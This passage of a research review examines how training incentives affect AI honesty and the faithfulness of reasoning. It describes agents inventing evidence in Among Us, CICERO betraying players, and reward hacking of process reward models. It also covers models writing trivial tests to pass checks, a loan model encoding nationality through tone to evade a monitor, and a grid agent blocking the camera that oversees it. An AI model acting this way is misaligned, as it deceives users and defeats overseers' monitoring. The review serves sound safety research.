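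Protecting the language therefore didn't protect the strategy. The dialogue acts give a person something extra to read, since "propose $36" five times in a row is plainly stubborn, but they don't show whether the sentence justifying the price is true. He et al. didn't measure honesty, and the component that picked sentences chose ones that fit the conversation well, without checking them against the facts about the item.

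### Accusations and invented evidence

In the game *Among Us*, crewmates try to work out which player is secretly an imposter who is killing them. After someone finds a body, the players discuss it and vote to eject a suspect. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to play a simple version with four crewmates and one imposter, without examples of human play.

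Winning is a poor guide to which messages helped, so the researchers added two training signals. For listening, each crewmate had to predict the imposter after every message, with a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right player. For speaking, the reward was the change in the crewmates' combined belief in the right answer:

reward = (sum of *p* after the message) − (sum of *p* before it)

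If three living crewmates suspect the true imposter with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and a message changes those probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the speaker earns 0.4.

The original model won less than 20% of games. The fully trained crewmates won twice as often as crewmates trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and they still won 51% to 56% of games after the imposters trained against them. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from the listening signal.

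The trained crewmates accused suspects by name and cited evidence, such as seeing a player leave the room where the body was. Sometimes they made the evidence up. This could increase their speaking reward, since an invented sighting that points to the right player is rewarded as much as a real one. The imposters, whose speaking reward was reversed, learned to accuse someone else in the same style as the crewmates. Sarkar and colleagues caution that small models are bad at recalling details, so some of the false evidence may be mistakes.

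When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to send blank lines and vote out whoever spoke, which won nearly every game until the imposters adapted. The researchers prevented this by freezing one crewmate's weights so that it couldn't learn the convention, which changed the strategy from silence to argument. A separate penalty for moving away from the original model kept the messages in English. When the penalty was too weak, the agents wrote random tokens and stopped improving, so we can't tell from those runs how honest a working private code would have been.

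### CICERO and its promises

Meta's CICERO tied messages to actions more directly. It plays *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Players don't have to keep their promises. CICERO's planner chooses moves for itself and for the player it is talking to, and a language model writes a message to fit those moves.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) trained that model on human messages labelled with the moves they implied. Human players lie, so the researchers built the labelling system from situations in which a lie detector judged the player truthful. Experts later found 93% of CICERO's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board but not the plan. In 40 online games, CICERO averaged more than double its human opponents' score, and the researchers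 described it as "largely honest and helpful".

The design still left room for deception, even when each message matched CICERO's current plan. CICERO recalculated its plan after every message, so it could make a promise and then change the plan. The moves it used for later turns came from a model of human play instead of the planner, which makes long-term promises less reliable. A filter also blocked messages that would hurt CICERO's position, for instance by revealing an attack.

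*AI Deception* (2023) argues that CICERO did deceive people, and gives an example of planned betrayal. Playing as France, CICERO conspired with Germany to trick England. It gained England's trust by promising protection in the North Sea, then told Germany that they were ready to attack.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often players broke promises in 24 new games by comparing the moves they promised in messages with the moves they made. CICERO broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. The method is rough, since only about half of the cases it flagged were real, and it misses broken alliances like the one with England. CICERO was probably more reliable than people about its next move, but that doesn't show it was honest over a whole game. The researchers also didn't count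 broken promises by a version of CICERO whose messages weren't linked to its plans, so the figures don't show how much the link helped.

### Can people spot the lies?

The players in those games also marked their own lies and the messages they thought were lies. They suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages but only 7.1% of messages from people, although people broke more commitments. They told 45 lies to other human players and flagged 162 human messages as lies, but only five messages were in both groups, so being able to read the messages helped them very little in detecting lies.

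*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared people and language models playing the deception game Mafia and found that deceptive models were harder to detect than deceptive people.

Readable messages are more useful to someone who can check them against something else. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) compares newer language models' promises with their moves and reports that the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. This isn't comparable to CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, including many that contain no promise. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a resource game announced their next action, and 44% of the announcements were dishonest when the agents had no permission to lie. Permission raised this to 65%. Some mismatches could be changes of plan, but nobody could have counted them if the agents had used a private code.

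### Does lying pay?

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on what agents learn from bargaining for profit. A buyer and a seller each have a price limit, and in each round both send a message and an offer. In one game, the seller called $1.95 a fair price when its limit was $1.29. A judge model that knew both limits rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), with 2 for withholding information without lying.

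Five existing models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between about 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both sides' limits and the other side didn't. Their misleading claims didn't get them better deals. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer still took 58% to 70% of the available gain.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training the buyer shifted the price in the buyer's favour by about 45% of the available gain and cut its honesty score by 0.35. Training the seller cut the honesty score by up to 0.72. So keeping the model close to its original English didn't prevent it from becoming less honest.

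This still doesn't show that the lies produced the extra profit. When one model learned both roles, its offers went past the other side's limit, but its messages stayed as bland as before, so a supervisor who read only the messages would have noticed little. Miceli-Barone and colleagues see the failure more in the offers than in the language.

Other results are also mixed. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and the models began to misdescribe products and invent facts. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model rewarded for profit moved from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion, which needn't involve lying. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,100 games of *Among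 Us* between untrained agents and found that they mostly equivocated, which rarely helped them win. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents permitted to deceive did so more often but were no more successful.

For readability to make lying less rewarding, detection has to cost the liar something. Suppose the truth earns 0, an undetected lie earns *g*, a detected one loses *c*, and the chance of detection is *d*. Lying then pays on average if

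(1 − *d*)*g* > *dc*

The *Diplomacy* players caught 5 of 45 lies, so *d* was about 0.11, and *c* would have to be more than eight times *g* to deter lying. Punishing agents whenever people became suspicious would also have punished CICERO more than the human players who broke more promises. Most of these training experiments had no penalty for a detected lie, beyond the chance that the partner would refuse the deal.

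Training agents directly to be honest may be more promising than relying on readable messages. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reports that general honesty training carried over to a simulated insider-trading task, where working in groups had made agents more deceptive.

### The missing comparison

Only one experiment comes close to comparing readable and unreadable messages under the same incentives. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) used a game much like the one with books and hats, but gave agents proposals with a fixed meaning, arbitrary symbols, both, or neither.

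Selfish agents achieved 87% of the best possible joint score with both channels, 75% with symbols alone and 77% with no communication. They mostly repeated the same symbol. Agents that shared a reward did learn to use the symbols and reached 99%.

Selfish agents had reason to ignore the symbols. If a symbol came to mean "I want the cherries", an agent could gain by sending it falsely, and its partner would then learn to disregard it. English words already have meanings that a partner understands. In the books-and-hats game, the partner had also learned from mostly honest people and was no longer being trained, so it couldn't learn to be suspicious. Readable language may therefore have made bluffing more rewarding in that game, although nobody tested this.

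Cao and colleagues can't settle the question, because their proposals were binding as well as readable, and they didn't measure deception. The other experiments lack the comparison altogether:

| Experiment | Message types compared | Was honesty compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | English only | No, examples of bluffing only |
| He and colleagues | Training on words or on acts, both readable | No |
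| Sarkar and colleagues | English only, apart from failed runs | No, examples of false evidence only |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues, CICERO playing itself | Full English, messages about moves, random human messages | No, score only |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | English only | Yes, before and after training |
| Cao and colleagues | Fixed-meaning proposals, arbitrary symbols, both, neither | No |

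So no one has measured how readability affects honesty. Researchers could now do this, because language models can send each other lists of numbers from inside their networks instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, estimates that such messages carry a thousand to ten thousand times as much information per step as text. Researchers could train negotiators with each kind of message and measure deception by asking the listener what it believes before and after every message, as Sarkar and colleagues did with their crewmates. A message would count as deceptive if it reliably moved the listener away from the truth to the sender's advantage, whether or not anyone could read it.

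## Rewarding reasoning steps that are correct or easy to check

School mathematics allows a cleaner comparison than bargaining because every problem has a known answer and people can check each step of the solution. Researchers can train one model to reach correct answers and another to take correct steps, then compare how the two models reach their answers.

### How process supervision works

In process supervision, people label individual reasoning steps, and a *process reward model* learns from those labels to score new steps. An *outcome reward model* also gives a score after each step, but it learns only from whether the final answer was right.

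Suppose a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, *x*. A model correctly writes 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7), then incorrectly expands this to 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 and answers *x* = 7. Process labels mark the three steps as correct, incorrect and incorrect, which shows where the mistake is. Outcome labels mark all three steps as incorrect because the final answer is wrong.

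A developer can use the scores to pick the best of many finished solutions, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged, or to train that model. For training, Uesato and colleagues had the model propose 96 versions of the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this until the model reached an answer. They then trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a more direct method, which rewards the model at the end of every step.

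### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter models on grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct answer came with at least one step that people judged faulty.

The most outcome-based model wrote many solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right answer, regardless of the reasoning steps. The most process-based model imitated solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

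| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
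| Human solutions, then step scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models were about equally accurate, but the one trained only on right answers used faulty reasoning nearly twice as often. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly found 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12. The answer is right, so a developer who checked only answers would have rewarded the solution.

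The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy because they come from only 200 correct answers per model, and the human judges often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both judges saw it, the rates for the first two models are 7.9% and 4.8%. If one judge is enough, the rates rise to 31.7% and 18.0%, but the order stays the same.

The second model learned by imitation, so this comparison doesn't show what step rewards do. The last two rows are a better test, and there the extra training on step scores made no clear difference to the reasoning. But in both rows, the process reward model was already filtering out faulty solutions. When a majority vote replaced that filter, training on step scores cut wrong answers from 22.3% to 17.6%, so it did change the policy. Uesato and colleagues didn't report how often that policy's reasoning was faulty without the filter.

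The outcome reward model learned without any step labels, but training on its scores still cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. By contrast, an assistant may get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

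It is also unclear how much the first two models differ in their underlying reasoning. Uesato and colleagues note that most of the reasoning happens inside the network and needn't match the written steps. When they tested their models on pre-algebra problems from another dataset, the models all got 60% to 70% wrong, with no clear pattern by type of training. If imitating human solutions had taught a much sounder method, the model trained that way would probably have done better on these problems.

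### Choosing solutions and training on step scores

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison on harder problems with a version of GPT-4 and 800,000 step labels. Their process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the estimated chances that each step was correct, so ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%. The highest-scoring solution from a large sample was correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the solutions it chose were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model.

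This is good evidence that step labels make better reward models, but little evidence about what a policy learns from them. The same fixed model wrote all the solutions, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train it with reinforcement learning. A reward model that picks from sampled solutions can find only what the model that wrote them already produces. Training applies the same preference repeatedly, so it can make rare kinds of text common, including text that the reward model overrates. Lazaridou and colleagues found a similar difference between selection and training in their caption experiments, where people understood the speaker best when the reward was used only to choose among its captions.

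In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, with the score from a process reward model as its only reward. They did this with two publicly available reward models.

One of these, from Skywork, estimates the chance of eventual success at each step, and the last step's estimate is the score for the whole solution. During training the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 as the model being trained learned to write elaborate but flawed mathematics, while its accuracy never got above 3% to 4%.

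To find out what the reward model was responding to, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the untrained model's solutions scored 0.246. The trained model's scored 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rewording. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but the reasoning can't have improved much, because nearly all the answers were still wrong.

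The other reward model, from Qwen, looks for the first mistake, and a solution's score is that of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model being trained was answering every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which scored perfectly because it contains no mistakes.

Here, rewarding good steps changed the model's strategy, since it stopped solving problems. A reader would notice the empty sentence at once, but the elaborate flawed solutions are harder to catch. Ordinary testing of the reward model wouldn't have given much warning, because before training, rewording a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1. Style had a large effect only in solutions from a model that had trained against the scores.

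The experiment is harsher than normal practice, because the model was so small that it could solve almost none of the problems at the start, and it got no reward for right answers. Uesato and colleagues used easier problems, trained for at most five rounds and kept the model from the round with the best final answers, which probably helped them avoid the worst of this.

The problem also occurs in large-scale reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of a large reasoning model, reports that learned reward models were prone to reward hacking at that scale, whether they scored outcomes or steps. DeepSeek therefore scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules, such as checking the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) keeps the step scores but uses a verifier to control when they count.

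### Making solutions easy to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded solutions that a much weaker model could check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

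In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from more heavily trained models as on solutions from less heavily trained ones.

The alternative is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a *verifier* whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power. The prover should write a solution that the verifier accepts. This solution should be correct if the prover is told to be helpful and incorrect if it is told to be sneaky.

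Each round starts by training the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier. Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role. The reward is:

- −1 if *v* is zero or less
- +*v* if *v* is positive and the answer suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
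- −*v* if *v* is positive and the answer doesn't suit the role

A helpful prover therefore loses as much from a convincing wrong answer as it gains from an equally convincing right one. When a sneaky prover finds a trick that works, examples of it go into the verifier's next training set. Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the examples carry over.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions, but the prover's accuracy had risen only about half as much as it did with training on answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026) give the final accuracies as 60% for the prover and 80% for training on answers alone in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

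The sneaky prover also improved. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover set up the problem correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, all its arithmetic was right, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75. When GPT-4 graded solutions piece by piece, later sneaky solutions still contained at least one bad piece, but the other pieces had become sounder.

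People also found the later sneaky solutions harder to catch, although Kirchner and colleagues describe this test as a pilot that may have been flawed. The same network wrote the helpful and sneaky solutions, and the same verifier rewarded both for being convincing. Pressure to write clearly made true solutions easier to confirm, but it also made false ones harder to reject. The helpful prover's solutions stayed correct because they were checked against an answer key.

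The researchers told the sneaky prover to write false solutions, but a prover can also learn to do this without being told. In another version of the game, they removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. In the early rounds it learned to write convincing wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell below 20%. This took longer in later rounds, and eventually the prover failed to fool some verifiers during a full training run. However, people did not get significantly better at judging these solutions, in a test with the same possible flaws.

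Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can check it, regardless of how the model reached it. Their results don't directly show whether the helpful prover reasons differently. Its lower accuracy suggests that it does, because the model could only work through a problem in the text that the verifier graded. Solving a problem several ways probably catches mistakes but is messy to read, so a prover under pressure to write one clean derivation would lose that benefit.

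Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the loss of accuracy by letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its reasoning into a checkable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system with much smaller models. Their solver answered 57.0% of problems correctly, and accuracy was 56.9% after a translator rewrote its solutions. A prover trained in the original way answered 22.3% correctly, though Kim and Lee note that it might have done better with room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

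The translator removes the drawback by leaving the solver's strategy unchanged. Its proof has to reach the solver's answer but doesn't have to follow the solver's reasoning, so it may help a person check whether the answer is right but shows very little about how the solver got it. If the solver cheated, the translator would still have to write a plausible argument for the same answer.

### Approving steps without rewarding what follows

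Step-level feedback can fail even when the scores for individual steps are reasonable. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step also gets credit for rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to take an innocent-looking step because it makes cheating easier afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it changes what each action tries to maximise:

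- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of this action

The overseer, a person or another model, bases its approval on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing the outcome. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not thoroughness. As a hypothetical example of how this goes wrong, suppose thorough tests score 0.90 and the code passes 60% of them, while easy tests score 0.88 and the code passes 95%.

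| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Ordinary training counts | MONA counts, when choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | **0.90** |
| Easy | 0.88 | 0.95 | **1.83** | 0.88 |

The real model did much the same. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was identical, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on hidden tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code. Both models received the same feedback on each step, and both tried the cheat during training.

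The second experiment is closer to the problem of hidden reasoning. A model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

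With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but it made better decisions than anyone could without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary said she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little disposable income.

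Swapping nationalities in this way made the ordinary model's decisions much worse and had no effect on the MONA model's. The MONA model scored about as well as a model that ignores nationality can. Both models wrote readable summaries that passed the monitor, but only the ordinary model was using nationality to decide. MONA therefore changed the model's strategy and not just its wording. The hidden tests in the programming experiment provide the same kind of evidence.

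Credit for later success taught the ordinary model to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, with or without a penalty from the monitor for mentioning it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

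A third experiment involved no text. An agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so it could push both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as intended.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that simply returns the expected answer for each test. It can also rule out good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, that an overseer wouldn't have approved because experts took it for a blunder until the game was over.

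The approval also has to be independent of results. In another version of the loan experiment, the overseer based its approval of a summary on how well a frozen copy of the decision-maker decided after reading it. The model soon learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone again, because this steered the frozen copy towards the right decision. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines how much approval can depend on outcomes before MONA turns back into ordinary training.

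Two developers could both reward good steps through process supervision and still give their models quite different incentives, depending on whether a step also gets credit for later rewards. The ordinary models in *MONA* received feedback on every step but still cheated, because later rewards outweighed that feedback. When Uesato and colleagues trained on step scores, they treated each step as a separate episode, so a step earned nothing from what came after it.

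### Rewarding a single language

Some requirements apply only to the form of the reasoning. An early version of DeepSeek-R1, trained mainly on whether its answers were right, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. For the final version, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words

DeepSeek used a reward equal to the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English and 80 of 100 words are English, the reward is 0.8. The formula doesn't measure what the words mean, so a correct derivation, a wrong one and a plan to cheat all get the same reward if they are written entirely in English. DeepSeek reports that the reward slightly reduced performance but made the text more readable.

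The small loss might mean that switching languages had been helping the model reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this by preventing a model from switching as it wrote, without retraining it. Forcing the model to reason only in Chinese lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on one set of mathematics problems but raised it on another set. The effect of mixing languages on reasoning therefore depends on the problems and on which language the model handles better.

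Models can also game a language reward. *Think Natively* (2025) introduced M-Thinker, a model trained with a strict reward for thinking in the language of the question. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that this kind of training often produces poor text full of English and Chinese words. The reward came from a language detector that passed or failed the whole response, while a stronger judge model gave a separate reward for good reasoning. The model apparently learned to keep reasoning in English and Chinese, where it was strongest, and to add just enough of the required language to pass the detector. DeepSeek's formula is harder to game this way because every foreign word lowers the score.

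## How faithful reasoning is when only the answer is rewarded

Researchers need a baseline of what models write when nobody grades their reasoning before they can tell what a reward for good steps or for a single language changes. DeepSeek-R1 comes close to this baseline, except that it was also rewarded for using a single language.

Researchers use three main tests of faithfulness. They plant a hint in a question and see whether the model mentions using it, cut or corrupt the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or give the reasoning to a monitor and see whether the monitor can work out what the model did.

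### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, before today's reasoning models existed. They added something to the prompt that favoured a particular answer, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the hint, but their written reasoning gave other explanations and didn't mention the hint. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the reasoning stays roughly the same while the answer changes with the hint, the reasoning can't be the only thing that determines the answer.

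In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which both learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. When a model had used a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

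Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

The researchers suspected that the questions were too easy for the models to need their reasoning. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the outcome, and expected it to rely more on its reasoning and so mention hints more often. The rate at which it mentioned them first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite much more of the same training. Outcome reward therefore made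 the reasoning somewhat more faithful, even though nothing required it to be readable.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the training environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, the model was given a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint pointing to fish. It wrote a long argument for fish and never mentioned the hint.

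Only the answer was rewarded, so hiding the hint could not raise the model's reward. The model probably didn't mention the hint because copying an answer takes almost no reasoning, unlike a shortcut that requires a written plan.

### How much the rates depend on the test

Models trained to reason seem to mention hints more often than ordinary chat models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. But outcome reward isn't the only difference between the two models, because R1's training also included the language reward and some example solutions.

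Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with almost no relationship to the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Example | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | The model supposedly chose B in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
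| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question give the answer as B | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | Someone got into the answer key and found B | 79.4% |

A sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. The models most often mentioned hints that involved breaking rules. This pattern would help people monitor misconduct, but R1 showed the opposite pattern in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

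Young also got a rate of 74.8% for R1, nearly double the earlier 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the version of R1 may have been different, and the judge model counted more things as an acknowledgement. The measured rate also depends on the method of judging. A single judge model found acknowledgements in 69.7% of cases overall, while keyword matching combined with a panel of judges found them in 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%, ranking it seventh and first respectively. A figure such as "25% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact hints and judging method.

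The difference between reasoning and final answers is larger and probably more robust. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. Text that training doesn't grade directly appears to include much that the graded text leaves out.

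### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A model could mention every hint and still write reasoning that has no effect on its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by changing the model's reasoning. The main model had 175 billion parameters and was trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. It reasoned step by step because it was prompted to, not because it had learned to through reinforcement learning on hard problems.

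"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer at that point. On algebra word problems, the model's answer with full reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the answer was usually determined before the model wrote anything.

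The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from there, got 6%, found that this wasn't among the options and chose 4.67%. It was clearly using the altered reasoning, since it could have gone back to the question and chosen 7.2%.

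Reasoning can affect answers without improving accuracy much. On a set of logic questions, the written reasoning influenced answers more than on any other set except algebra, but it raised accuracy only from about 42% to 43%. On algebra, it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%.

Two further changes tested whether the written reasoning was helping the model in ways a reader couldn't see. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave the model the same amount of extra text to process but didn't make it more accurate, so the extra processing alone wasn't helping. Having another model reword the reasoning also made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the useful information was in the meaning and not in a private code. Both results come from one 2023 model, and training that rewards only outcomes could still produce a private code in later models.

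The reasoning text had less effect on larger models' answers. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, the text also had less effect when the model was larger or the sums were easier. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether this pattern holds in other families of models and, as its title suggests, whether the measure reflects accuracy instead. It might, because a strong model that already gets the answer right without reasoning is unlikely to change it.

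Recent models also vary. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often removing one piece of the material changed a model's answer. For MiniMax-M2.5, this happened at least 66% of the time on each of four simple tasks. Three other models, including a version of Claude Opus, mostly reached higher rates only when the material was mixed, such as a review that praises a film's story but criticises its acting, and those rates were still only 28% to 35%.

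Written reasoning can score low on these tests and still be true. A model may add two small numbers internally and then write out the same addition correctly. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that there was no independent record of the model's internal reasoning to compare with the text. Their tests can show that an answer depends on the text, but not whether the text leaves out other things the answer depends on.

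### Does gibberish do useful work?

Some models rewarded only for their answers write reasoning that is hard to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jozdien, 2025) examined 14 models. R1, its early version R1-Zero, and QwQ often filled their reasoning with nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, but wrote their final answers in clear prose. Claude models' reasoning was easier to read. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and in larger models trained the same way.

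When Jozdien cut the reasoning off where it became too hard to read, accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the hard-to-read text was helping. It doesn't show that such text works better than plain language would, because the cut left the model with less reasoning of any kind.

The blogger nostalgebraist then reran the R1 experiment with the same code but a different hosting company, and reported the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. A judge model scored how hard each text was to read.

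| Where R1 was running | Average illegibility score | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original host | 4.3 | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| New host | 2.3 | 40.5% | 28.8% |

None of the new texts scored above 5 for illegibility, whereas the original study reported scores above 7 for 29.4% of R1's texts. Accuracy improved most on the questions where the original reasoning had been most illegible, with R1's error rate falling from 78% to 48%. The most likely explanation is that the original host had set the model up incorrectly. Jozdien agreed that bad setups had contaminated the R1 results and that the original paper didn't properly support some of its conclusions.

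Most of R1's gibberish therefore probably came from the server, not from what R1 had learned. But in nostalgebraist's experience, OpenAI's o3 also reasons very strangely on these questions, in a different way that doesn't look like a hosting error. Jozdien also points out that illegible reasoning could help a model, but less than legible reasoning would. If so, requiring a model to write plainly might not reduce its accuracy, but a developer would have to train a model with that requirement to find out.

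### Predicting what the model did

A developer who wants to catch misconduct may not need the reasoning to be complete, so long as a monitor can tell from it what the model is doing. OpenAI tested this in a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

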